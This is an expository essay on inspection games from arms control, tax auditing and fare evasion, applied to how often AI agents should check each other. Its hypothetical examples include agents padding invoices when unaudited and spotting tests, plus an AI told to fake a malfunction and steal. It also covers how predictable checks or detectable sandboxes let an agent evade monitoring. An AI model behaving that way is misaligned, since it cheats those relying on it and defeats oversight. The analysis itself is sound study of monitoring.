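# Inspection games from arms control and how often AI agents should check one another

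## Inspectors, inspectees and AI agents that check each other

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties over a rule, which may come from a treaty, a tax code, a contract or just a promise. The inspector wants the other party, the inspectee, to follow the rule and can check whether it does, but checks take resources or are limited in number. The inspectee would gain by breaking the rule undetected. Inspection games are part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security among their applications.

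The same conflict can arise between AI agents, which are programs, now usually built around a language model, that buy, negotiate or write software for an owner. An agent that is about to rely on another can inspect it first or check afterwards what it did. Checking every time may cost more than the deal is worth, but never checking encourages abuse.

In an inspection game, unlike in ordinary testing, the opponent plans around the checks. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults are random and nobody profits from hiding them. They also distinguish them from search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, where the hunted party breaks no rule by hiding. If a bug makes an agent garble one invoice in a hundred, that is a matter for quality control, because the error rate stays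 the same whether or not anyone checks. If the agent pads invoices only when it expects no audit, the rate of padding depends on the rate of auditing, and an estimate of one that ignores the other is of little use.

### Why neither side can settle on a fixed choice

Ticket checks on a tram are a simple example of the problem. Passengers board without showing a ticket, and an inspector occasionally asks to see one. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a ride costs 3 euros, the fine for being caught without a ticket is 60 euros, and each check costs the tram company 1.50 euros in staff time.

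If the company checks everyone, everyone buys a ticket. The company then spends 1.50 euros per passenger and catches no one, so it would do better to stop checking. If it checks no one, passengers who care only about money stop buying tickets. A single check would then cost 1.50 euros and bring in 60, so the company would do better to start checking again. For any fixed pair of choices, one side has a reason to change its own.

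A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone. The tram game has no Nash equilibrium in which each side does the same thing every time, but it has one in mixed strategies, which are choices made at random with fixed probabilities. If the company checks one passenger in twenty, a ride without a ticket costs 60/20 = 3 euros on average, the same as the ticket, so the passenger has no reason to prefer either. If one passenger in forty rides without paying, a check brings in 60/40 = 1.50 euros on average, the same as it costs, so the company has no reason to check more or less. These two rates form the equilibrium, and at them the company clears about 2.93 euros a passenger, compared with 1.50 if it checked everybody.

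Individual passengers do not need to choose at random, because it makes no difference to the company whether every passenger dodges one ride in forty or one passenger in forty dodges every ride. The fare and the fine determine how often the company checks, while the rate of cheating depends on the fine and the cost of a check. Cheaper inspections therefore reduce cheating without changing how often the company inspects. The general formulas in the next section explain this odd result.

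Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compared this model with a real case. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. In equilibrium they should cover all of it. Avenhaus found that Munich's checking rate was roughly right for its fare and fine, so the rate did not explain the shortfall. Part of his explanation is that the checks were not purely random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. He also points out that the inspectors did not allow enough for differences in how often, when and how long passengers ride. An AI agent that can tell a test from real work has the same advantage as a dodger who recognises the inspectors.

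### From test-ban treaties to a branch of game theory

The theory of inspection games began with nuclear arms control. Avenhaus dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. A ban on underground nuclear tests was hard to verify because seismographs pick up earthquakes as well as explosions, and inspectors could not visit the site of every tremor. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, gives the inspector a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of events, such as tremors under a test ban or items off an assembly line under a limit on arms production. Dresher dropped the usual assumption of sampling theory that nobody interferes with the population being sampled, because a state that meant to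 cheat would try to make detection less likely.

Four years later, Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that an inspector can announce in advance how often it will inspect, while a party that has promised to comply can hardly announce that it will break its promise. A later section shows how much the inspector gains by announcing its plan. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, presents a civilian version of the Dresher–Maschler game, with a customs inspector and a smuggler.

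*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the subsequent history into three phases. Until about 1968, the work focused mainly on the test ban and treated game theory more thoroughly than measurement error. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then shifted attention to material accountancy, which compares the nuclear material a plant should hold with what inspectors measure there. Because measurements are never exact, a shortfall may be due to theft or measurement error, so the models had to include statistical decision theory. From 1985, new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons made verification more intrusive, while events in Iraq and North Korea exposed failures in the existing system.

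The inspector under the non-proliferation treaty is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its objectives, set out in a document quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, are the timely detection of diverted nuclear material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The second objective is close to a verbal description of the inspection game. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field for 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

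Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists often reproach game theorists for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. The IAEA has itself written that the deterrent side of its safeguards matters in very few real cases, if any. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show compliance to be an equilibrium without working out what a violator would gain. That seems right, but it leaves open how to tell whether inspections deter cheating. A long run of clean inspections, whether of a state or an AI agent, is what we would see both if the inspectee were honest and if the inspections were deterring it.

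*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, surveys auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance alongside arms control. It treats limited inspection budgets and announced strategies as standard parts of the theory.

### Agents in the roles of inspector and inspectee

The roles carry over to AI agents without much forcing.

| Role | Nuclear safeguards | AI agents dealing with each other |
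|---|---|---|
| Inspector | The IAEA | The agent that relies on a counterpart, or an auditor that it pays |
| Inspectee | A state that has promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes | The counterpart, together with whoever built or configured it |
| Violation | Diverting nuclear material to weapons | Breaking the agreed terms: skipping work and billing for it, leaking data, misreporting results |
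| Inspection effort | Site visits, cameras, seals, measurements of material | Computing power, time and fees spent on reading code, running copies, testing or going through logs |
| Sanction | A report to the UN Security Council, with the political and economic measures that may follow | Loss of payment or a deposit, a damaged reputation, exclusion from later deals |

Verifying states' compliance with a treaty about AI would be a separate use of the theory. The inspectorate for such a treaty is a different subject. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, sketches such an inspectorate from arms control records.

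The tram model fits AI agents better than the treaty model in one respect. Avenhaus leaves the cost of inspection out of his treaty model because a treaty exists to secure compliance and the inspectorate is not funded by what it finds. Like the tram company, an agent that checks a counterpart pays for the checks out of the gains from its own deal, and it will stop checking when checks cost more than they save.

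The row for the inspectee leaves out whoever or whatever determined the agent's behavior before the deal began, whether an owner who wrote its instructions, a developer or a training process. A penalty deters only if it affects that source of the behavior. Fining a program will not change what its owner deploys if the owner can delete it and replace it under a new name. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because a state cannot be replaced this way. But software can be copied, so an inspector that examines one copy of an agent learns something about all of them.

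### What an inspection of an agent can consist of

Inspection here means any act that uses resources to reveal what a counterpart does or will do. These acts vary widely in the resources they require and in what they reveal.

Reading the code of a small program reveals nearly everything about it. An agent built on a language model is harder to inspect. A competent reader, human or machine, can fairly quickly follow its outer program, which contains its instructions, tools and permissions. But the agent also depends on the model's weights, often billions of numbers fixed by training, and nobody can tell how the model will act just by reading them. Reading therefore shows what an agent is instructed and able to do much better than it shows what the agent will do. It also places some of the burden on the inspectee, which must open files that may hold trade secrets.

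An inspector that can obtain a copy of the agent it is checking may run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where its actions have no outside effect. Each run takes about as much computing power as the real task, and one run is rarely enough because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Someone also has to build a realistic test environment. These tests show the inspector how the agent behaves in the situation that matters, provided the copy cannot tell it is being tested and the owner does not use a different version for the real task.

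Behavioural tests need less access. The inspector sends the agent prepared tasks and observes its answers. These tests usually take fewer resources than a full rehearsal, but they show only how the agent behaves on the cases tested, so the inspector has to guess how it behaves on others. Guessing may get harder as agents improve, because a more capable agent can respond to more details of its situation, and a test has to match every detail that the agent responds to.

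Interpretability tools aim to get round this by tracing the computations inside a model for signs of what it represents or intends, even when its answers contain no such signs. The tools require access to the weights and either skilled labour or heavy computation, and their results are still open to dispute.

Of the inspection methods, log review is the most like an ordinary audit. The inspector reads records of messages, payments and calls to other software after the work is over. Storing the logs costs little, and the main expense is reading them. Logs show what happened to the extent that they are complete and the inspectee had no chance to edit them.

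Mathematical models reduce most of this variety to a few numbers: the resources an inspection takes, how likely it is to detect a violation when there is one, and how often it accuses an innocent agent. The simplest models assume that inspections make no errors, and later ones allow for them.

Research on program equilibrium leaves out the first of these numbers. In this theory, each owner submits a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. An owner can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both owners submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither owner gains by switching to a different one, because the other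 owner's program would then defect. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, which it isn't for ordinary players. Most of this literature assumes that reading another program uses no resources. If reading does use resources, the tram problem returns, because an agent whose counterparts always turn out to be cooperative has no reason to keep reading them, and once it stops, they have no reason to stay cooperative.

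### Checks after the act and checks before the deal

A ticket inspector on a tram deters fare evasion by fining passengers who are already riding without a ticket, while a barrier at a station entrance stops people without a ticket from getting in.

A check after the act, such as a log review, shows what a counterpart did and leads to a penalty for a violation. When checks are rare, most violations go unexamined, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the ones that are missed. There also has to be a way to impose it, whether through a court, a platform that holds a deposit, or a market in which reputations spread.

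A check before the deal lets an inspector predict what a counterpart will do and refuse the deal if it expects cheating. This requires no court or deposit, because the inspector can walk away, and the would-be cheat loses only what the deal would have brought. It depends instead on predicting the counterpart's behaviour accurately. The clearest example is running a copy of the counterpart in a sandbox. Reading code and behavioural testing also count as checks before the deal if the results arrive while the inspector can still refuse, and as checks after it otherwise.

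## How often to inspect and how often to cheat in a single encounter

Suppose agent A buys work from agent B, such as a cleaned-up set of customer records. B can do the whole job, or skip part of it and bill for all of it. A can accept the delivery unchecked or pay to check it. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the two never meet again. The table shows what each gains or loses relative to an honest, unchecked deal.

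| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A does not check | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −50, B: 20 |
| A checks | A: −2, B: 0 | A: −12, B: −80 |

Four differences between these numbers determine the solution:

- The inspection cost, c, is what one check costs A, here 2.
- The value of a catch, r, is how much better off A is when it catches a cheat than when it misses one, before the cost of the check. A missed cheat leaves A at −50 and a caught one at −10 before the check, so r is 40.
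- The gain from cheating, g, is what B makes by cheating uncaught instead of complying, here 20.
- The penalty, f, is how much worse off a caught cheat is than an uncaught one. B drops from 20 to −80, so f is 100, which includes the lost profit as well as the fine.

The problem is interesting only if r is larger than c and f is larger than g. If a catch were worth less to A than a check costs, A would never check. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, B would cheat even under constant inspection.

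### Solving for the two rates

Let x be the probability that B cheats. If A does not check, it expects −50x. If it checks, it expects −2 when B is honest and −12 when B cheats, which averages −2 − 10x. Checking is better when 40x is more than 2, that is, when B cheats more than 5% of the time. Below 5%, not checking is better. At exactly 5%, A expects −2.5 either way.

A checks with probability y. B gets 0 if it is honest, whether or not A checks. If it cheats, it gets 20 when A does not check and −80 when A does, for an average of 20 − 100y. B therefore does better by cheating when A checks less than 20% of the time, and at exactly 20% B expects 0 whether or not it cheats.

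These two break-even points together make the only Nash equilibrium. If B cheated more than 5% of the time, A would check every delivery, and B would then do better to stop cheating. If B cheated less than that, A would stop checking and B would do better to cheat every time. The same reasoning rules out any inspection rate other than 20%. In letters, A gains rx − c by checking and B gains g − fy by cheating, and setting each to zero gives the general result:

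x* = c/r = 2/40 = 5%

y* = g/f = 20/100 = 20%

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same two ratios in almost the same way, but for police and citizens instead of buyers and sellers.

In equilibrium, 76 deals in 100 are honest and unchecked. In another 19, A pays to check honest work. B cheats in the remaining five, and A misses four of those cheats and catches one. Averaged over all deals, the missed cheats cost A 2.00, the checks on honest work 0.38 and the caught cheat 0.12, for the total of 2.5 above. B averages 0, because it gains 20 in each of the four deals where A misses the cheat and loses 80 in the one where A catches it. Compared with honest, unchecked work, A loses 2.5 a deal and B is no better off.

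### Why each rate depends on the other side's payoffs

B's cheating rate, c/r, depends only on A's costs and benefits, and A's inspection rate, g/f, depends only on B's. People often find this hard to accept, partly because textbooks tend to say each player chooses its rate "so as to make the other indifferent", which sounds like an odd goal for a selfish agent.

Neither agent has to want these rates, but once they are reached, neither has a reason to change its behavior. As long as B cheats more than 5% of the time, A has a reason to check more, and more checks reduce cheating. At 5%, checking more no longer benefits A. That threshold depends on the resources A uses for a check and the loss it avoids by catching B. How much B stands to gain by cheating doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how often A must inspect to keep B there.

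*Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* (Rasmusen, 1992) gives a good example from American football. The attacking captain can pass the ball or run with it, and the defence must prepare for one or the other. Suppose the captain becomes jealous of the attention his receivers get, and so comes to dislike passing. In equilibrium he still passes exactly as often as before, but the defence guards against the pass less often because it knows he is reluctant to throw.

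The equilibrium requires only that a player's choices look random to the opponent, which is Rasmusen's answer to the complaint that nobody rolls dice before acting. A captain could pass whenever the number of seconds left on the clock is even, as long as the other team doesn't know the rule.

The requirement that choices look random is harder to meet in software, because B may be able to work out which deliveries A will check if it can read A's code or run a copy of it. A then needs a source of randomness that B cannot see or reproduce, since a 20% inspection rate does not deter cheating if B knows in advance which 20% A will check.

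### When checks become cheaper

Suppose the price of a check falls from 2 to 1, perhaps because computing power gets cheaper. B's cheating rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, A still checks 20% of deliveries, and A's average loss halves to 1.25. This is the same odd result as in the tram example. If A permanently checked more often, B would stop cheating altogether, and A would then have no reason to keep paying for checks.

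A's inspections are more useful now than before the price fell, even though they catch fewer cheats. A used to catch one cheat in every 100 deals and now catches one in 200, with the same number of checks. An owner who judges the inspections by what they find could easily conclude that they are half as productive and cut them, which would bring the cheating back.

Raising the value of a catch also reduces cheating, but there is less room to raise it. Even if A recovered its whole loss whenever it caught a cheat, r would rise only from 40 to 50, and cheating would fall to 4%. The cost of a check can fall much further. Cutting it to a tenth of the original reduces cheating to 0.5%.

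### The penalty paradox

If the penalty doubles instead, from 100 to 200, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%, and B still cheats in 5% of deals.

A gains nothing from checking less often. It spends 0.20 a deal on inspection instead of 0.40, but more cheats escape, and the extra losses exactly offset the savings, so its average payoff is still −2.5. The harsher penalty changes how often A checks and how many cheats it catches, but leaves both agents' average payoffs the same.

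This contradicts the usual economic account of deterrence, which goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, write a criminal's expected profit in that account as the gain from the crime minus the chance of detection times the punishment. If the punishment goes up and the chance of detection stays the same, the expected profit falls and people commit less crime.

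The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected to the second half of that condition. His example is a driver in a hurry who wonders whether the police are nearby. The chance of meeting police depends on how drivers behave, because police who find nobody speeding have reason to work elsewhere. A driver who weighs the outcomes as if that chance were fixed, like the chance of rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella, commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The name refers to the castaway who behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

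He then solves a game with the same structure as A and B's and proves that a heavier penalty lowers the rate of enforcement but doesn't change the rate of violation. He gets the same result for rewards. If B earned an extra 5 whenever it was honest, checked or not, its gain from cheating would fall to 15, A would check 15% of the time instead of 20%, and B would still cheat in 5% of deals. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used the argument against both usual remedies for crime, better social conditions and tougher sentences.

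Tsebelis does not deny that a heavier penalty works at first. If the penalty doubles and A still checks 20% of deliveries, B loses 20 on average by cheating and would stop at once. The dispute is over whether A then notices that it is finding no cheating and checks less often. If it does, cheating returns, but if A never adjusts, Becker's conclusion holds.

Tsebelis's real-world evidence is much weaker than his theory. He relies mainly on a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime, and he treats that finding as indirect support for his theory. But many things could hide a deterrent effect. For example, Tsebelis himself notes that legislators tend to raise penalties when crime is rising. Rauhut and Junker list some field studies that find punishment effects and others that do not.

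### What the critics disputed

The following year, the *American Political Science Review* printed *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange in which Bianco and Ordeshook attacked the argument and Tsebelis defended it. Bianco wanted a repeated game instead of a single encounter, and the exchange's subtitle also raises the question of whether two players are enough.

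In Rauhut and Junker's account, Bianco suggested that the inspectee might strike a deal with the inspector not to commit the crime. In the example, the obvious deal is for B to stay honest and A to stop checking. That would save A 2.5 each time, but B would still get 0, so A would have to share the saving. If A paid B 1 for each honest delivery, B would have to expect more than 20 further deals for the arrangement to be worth more than cheating once for 20. A would also have to find out when B broke its word, and if it could only do so by checking, it would again have to decide how often to check. Repetition can therefore help, but mainly where bad work comes to light without an inspection.

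Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, made a more damaging criticism. They agree that in a mixed equilibrium a change in one player's payoffs affects only the other player's mix, which they call the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition, but they show that this fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had claimed that his two rates would stay the same under that order of play. The critics are right on this point, as the section on announced inspection rates will show. Even when both sides move at once, they find, the proposition holds only for small changes in payoffs and only when the players choose from separate options instead of a continuous range.

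The example shows why the condition about small changes matters. If the penalty fell from 100 to 15, it would be smaller than the gain from cheating, so B would cheat in every deal and A would check every one. Changing the penalty can therefore have no effect on cheating over a wide range, but a large effect once the penalty drops below the gain from cheating.

The other condition matters more for AI agents. So far every check has cost A the same amount. But if the first few checks run on idle computers and later ones delay paying work, each further check costs more than the last. For example, an inspection rate of y might cost A 5y² per deal. A then raises its rate until the next check costs as much as it is expected to save, which happens when 10y = 40x. B still breaks even at an inspection rate of 20%, so cheating is still 5%. If the penalty doubles, the inspection rate falls to 10% and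 the last check A makes costs half as much. A is willing to make that check at a lower risk of cheating, so cheating falls to 2.5%.

The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector collects the fine, and the equilibrium rate of violation falls as the fine rises because the fine adds to what the inspector gains from a catch. This is also why the fine affected fare-dodging in the tram example, where the company kept the money. If A could keep the 80 that B pays when caught, r would be 120 instead of 40, and cheating would fall to about 1.7%.

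| Version of the game | Cheating rate when f = 100 | Cheating rate when f = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each check costs 2, and A receives none of the fine | 5% | 5% |
| Each further check costs more than the last | 5% | 2.5% |
| Each check costs 2, and A receives the whole fine | 1.7% | 0.9% |

In all three versions, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%. That half of the paradox is more robust than the claim that penalties have no effect on cheating, because that claim depends on details that a real market for AI agents might well lack.

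Tsebelis kept defending the stronger claim. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result in two models, one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly and one in which both have more than two options. His earlier argument about larger games wrongly assumed that any two-player game without a stable pair of fixed choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium, which is true when each side has two options but not in general. It also allowed for the possibility that a criminal facing a stiffer penalty for one crime would drop that crime from the mix. That might satisfy someone who wants to stop B leaking data and cares less about padded invoices. *Crime and Punishment* (Weissing and Ostrom, 1991) judged that his criticism of policy analysis that ignores strategic opponents had withstood objections. That seems a fair verdict on the fallacy, as distinct from the slogan about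 penalties.

### Paying the inspector instead

Tsebelis's advice, which follows from the formula, is to reduce violations by changing the monitor's payoffs. For example, a platform on which A and B trade could pay A a bounty of 40 for every cheat A catches. This would double the value of a catch to 80 and reduce cheating to 2.5%.

A bounty of more than 12 makes A prefer catching a cheat to an honest deal, which the formula does not show. A then has a motive to tempt B into cheating or to accuse B falsely. If A can also fix its inspection rate in advance, a large enough bounty raises cheating. A could hold its rate just under 20%, so that B cheats every time, and collect the bounty whenever it catches B. In the example, this pays A more than deterring B once the bounty passes 210. Subsidising inspections is safer than offering bounties, because a lower inspection cost gives A no motive to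 encourage cheating or make false accusations.

### What people did in the laboratory

The equilibrium gives a precise prediction that experimenters can test by changing only the penalty. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, did this with 196 people, some of whom could steal from each other while others could pay to inspect them. Rauhut and Junker report an experiment with the same number of people in the same roles. The two papers very probably use data from the same sessions, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

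In the experiment Rauhut and Junker describe, participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made each of them an inspectee or an inspector for 30 rounds. Every round, it randomly formed new groups of four, each with two inspectees and a separate inspector for each inspectee. An inspectee who stole from the other gained 5 points, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check their inspectee and received 10 for catching a thief. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Half of the sessions began with the low fine.

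For these payoffs, the formulas predict a theft rate of 5/10, or 50%, under both fines. The predicted inspection rate falls from 5/6, or 83%, under the lower fine to 5/25, or 20%, under the higher one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Fine and order | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
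| 6 points, first half | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25 points, second half | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, first half | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6 points, second half | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The higher fine reduced both theft and inspection. Based on the midpoint of each range, theft fell by about 20 percentage points in either order. Inspection fell, as Tsebelis expected, but only by about 16 points in one order and 10 in the other, compared with a predicted 63.

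The higher fine reduced theft largely because inspectors were sluggish in responding to it. With a fine of 25, a thief loses points on average once inspectors check more than 20% of the time, and they never came close to checking that rarely. They checked about 35% of the time, so a thief lost roughly 4 points on average. With a fine of 6, they checked about 52% of the time and a thief gained roughly 2. Inspectees therefore had good reason to steal less under the higher fine. Becker's theory fits their behaviour because inspectors kept the risk of detection far above the equilibrium level.

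Inspectees' choices did not closely match their financial incentives either. If they had cared only about points and had known the true inspection rate, all of them would have stolen under the low fine and none under the high one. Some may have disliked stealing, especially because the victim lost twice what the thief gained. But that cannot fully explain their choices, because inspectors had no such reason to hold back and made a similar mistake. Under the low fine, each check earned them about a point on average, yet they made only about half the checks they could have.

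In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) gave 200 people a similar game and changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the fine. Stronger incentives to inspect led to less crime, as the equilibrium predicts, but also to more inspection, which it does not predict. Participants thus showed both a strategic effect, in which one player's incentives change the other's behaviour, and a direct effect, in which they change that player's own behaviour. For an agent like A, this supports the main practical conclusion that making checks easier reduces cheating, though a human inspector would probably also check more often.

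*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. Standard theory predicts that in their game fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them, and in the experiment fines did deter. The prediction about fines follows when the fine goes to the inspector, so it doesn't contradict Tsebelis. The prediction about bonuses makes sense if the inspector has to pay them. Suppose A had to pay B a bonus of 3 each time a check found honest work. Checking an honest B would then cost A 5 instead of 2, so A would need a greater risk of cheating to justify a check, and B's cheating rate would rise from 5% to nearly 12%.

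### Whether software agents would make the same mistakes

The equilibrium assumes that each side knows how often the other cheats or checks and chooses the best response to that rate. The participants in Leipzig misjudged the rate and did not always choose the best response. Rauhut also compared their choices with a standard learning model and found that they learned only slowly.

To find out which failings mattered, Rauhut and Junker simulated the experiment with artificial agents. The agents had no information about their opponents' payoffs, so they kept a running average of the theft or inspection they had met so far and chose the more profitable action. Without any random error, their rates of theft and inspection fluctuated but averaged out at the equilibrium, and a higher fine reduced only inspection. Adding noise to the agents' estimates of the risk made each side begin to respond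 to its own payoffs, while making the decision itself partly random moved both rates towards 50%. A version in which each decision was about half random came closest to the human data.

That fit calls for some caution, because Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the simulation results depend heavily on the kind of noise used. The payoffs in the experiment also put the equilibrium rate of theft at 50%, the same rate people would produce by tossing coins, so the theft figures alone cannot distinguish careful strategy from guesswork. Still, the simulation shows that agents can end up near the equilibrium without reasoning about each other. They do need to keep accurate records and choose consistently, which ordinary software does well.

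Agents built on language models may be less consistent. Their output is partly random, they learned from text written by people, and their developers may have trained them to be honest whatever the payoffs. A later section reports how such agents behave in experiments.

Even a perfectly consistent agent in A's position would have trouble finding the equilibrium, because it would see the outcomes of so few deals. The inspectors in Leipzig learned after every round whether their inspectee had stolen, but if A learns only from its own checks, 100 deals give it 20 observations. If the true cheating rate is 5%, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 are clean. If the rate is 10%, twice the level at which A should check everything, the chance is still about 12%. The solution is more data rather than better reasoning, and copies of an agent that pool their inspection records would adjust much faster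 than a human inspector who has only their own memory.

Faster adjustment makes the penalty paradox more relevant to software than it was to the people in Leipzig. If A's owner wrote a 20% inspection rate into its code and never changed it, a higher penalty would deter B, as Becker said. If A recalculates the rate every night from its logs, the deterrent effect may be gone within days. The same can happen while a model is being trained. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that solves problems and a second one that audits it, with rewards shaping the behaviour of both. Their equilibrium audit rate is the solver's extra reward for misbehaving divided by what it loses when the auditor catches it, which is g/f again. They too conclude that stronger penalties deter the solver and weaken the auditor's incentive to look, but they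 add that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium. They propose continuing to change the rewards as the two systems adapt.

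## Analysing a counterpart before deciding to deal with it

In the last section, B would lose 80 if A caught it cheating. An agent that deals with strangers may have no court or platform to impose such a loss. In that case, its only sanction is to refuse the deal after checking the counterpart.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this situation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They take any two-player game and give one player, the simulator, an extra option. It can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn what the other player is about to do, and then choose its best reply. They call the result a simulation game. The simulator might run a copy of the other player or reason about its code. The mathematics is the same either way, as long as the prediction is always right.

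### A trust game with an option to simulate

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI does its job, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000, and nobody can punish Bobble afterwards. Alice can either hand over the money or decline the offer.

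Without simulation, Alice makes no deal with Bobble. She gains $25,000 from an honest AI and loses $100,000 to a dishonest one, so she hands over the money only if the risk of theft is below 20%. But Bobble would earn $150,000 by stealing the money and $25,000 by being honest, so it would steal.

Bobble earns nothing this way either, so it shares some of the AI's code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will steal. The AI doesn't know she has done this, or at least can't react to it. After a simulation, it only makes sense for Alice to trust the AI if it is honest and walk out if it isn't. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars.

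| | The AI is honest | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it without checking | Alice: 25, Bobble: 25 | Alice: −100, Bobble: 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | Alice: 18, Bobble: 25 | Alice: −7, Bobble: 0 |
| Alice walks out | Alice: 0, Bobble: 0 | Alice: 0, Bobble: 0 |

Alice and the AI both have to randomise, as on the tram. If Alice simulated every time, the AI would always be honest. But if the AI were always honest, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it, and then Bobble would do better to steal.

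Let x be the probability that the AI steals. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125x if she trusts it blindly and 18 − 25x if she simulates it. These are equal when x is 7%, and either choice then brings her $16,250 on average. Let y be the probability that she simulates. An honest AI earns Bobble 25 whether or not she does. A dishonest one earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, which averages 150(1 − y). Bobble is indifferent between the two when y is 5/6, and it then expects $25,000.

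Both probabilities follow from the formulas in the last section. The inspection cost c is 7. Alice gets −100 if she fails to foresee a theft and 0, before the cost of the simulation, if she foresees it, so the value of a catch r is 100 and the cheating rate c/r is 7/100. Bobble's gain g from stealing instead of being honest is 125. If Alice foresees the theft, Bobble gets 0 instead of 150, so f is 150 and the inspection rate g/f is 125/150.

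Alice is therefore playing an ordinary inspection game in which the only penalty is refusal, so she has to check often. When she turns away a dishonest AI, Bobble is only $25,000 worse off than it would have been with an honest one. If honest work earned Bobble only $5,000, Alice would have to simulate 97% of the time. For her to simulate just 20% of the time, the rate at which A checked B, someone would have to fine Bobble $475,000 for every attempted theft that a simulation exposed. The penalty paradox applies here too, so the fine would not change how often the AI steals or what either side expects to earn.

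In 1,000 such deals, about 930 AIs are honest and get the money. Alice turns away 58 dishonest ones, and 12 rob her. Together she and Bobble earn $41,250 a deal out of a possible $50,000. Simulations account for about $5,800 of the difference, nearly all of it spent on checking honest AIs, and the rest is profit lost on the deals Alice refuses.

### The equilibrium in which nobody deals

The game between A and B had only one equilibrium. Alice's game has others, because she can walk out.

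If Alice expects the AI to steal at least 72% of the time, trusting it without simulating it would be reckless. Simulating it would cost $7,000 and reveal an honest AI at most 28% of the time. Finding an honest AI is worth $25,000 to her, so the simulation is worth at most $7,000 on average, and she can do no better than walk out without running it. Bobble then earns nothing whatever it tells the AI to do, so it has no reason to make the AI honest. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own.

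Cheaper simulation makes this outcome harder to sustain but does not eliminate it. When a simulation costs $1,000, Alice walks out only if she expects theft at least 96% of the time. If someone paid her more than the cost of a simulation to run one, she would simulate whatever she expected, and Bobble would respond by making the AI honest. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that a counterpart could arrange this in practice, because the simulator would be tempted to check carelessly and keep the money.

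Both sides prefer the equilibrium with deals, but the theory does not predict which equilibrium they will reach. Bobble can announce that its AI is honest, but a dishonest company would say the same. A market in which agents could easily inspect each other might therefore still have no trade. The lack of inspections would then result from distrust, though it could look like a sign that inspections were useless.

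### What a simulation is worth

When the AI steals 7% of the time, a simulation usually doesn't change Alice's decision. In 7% of cases it saves her $100,000, so it is worth $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs.

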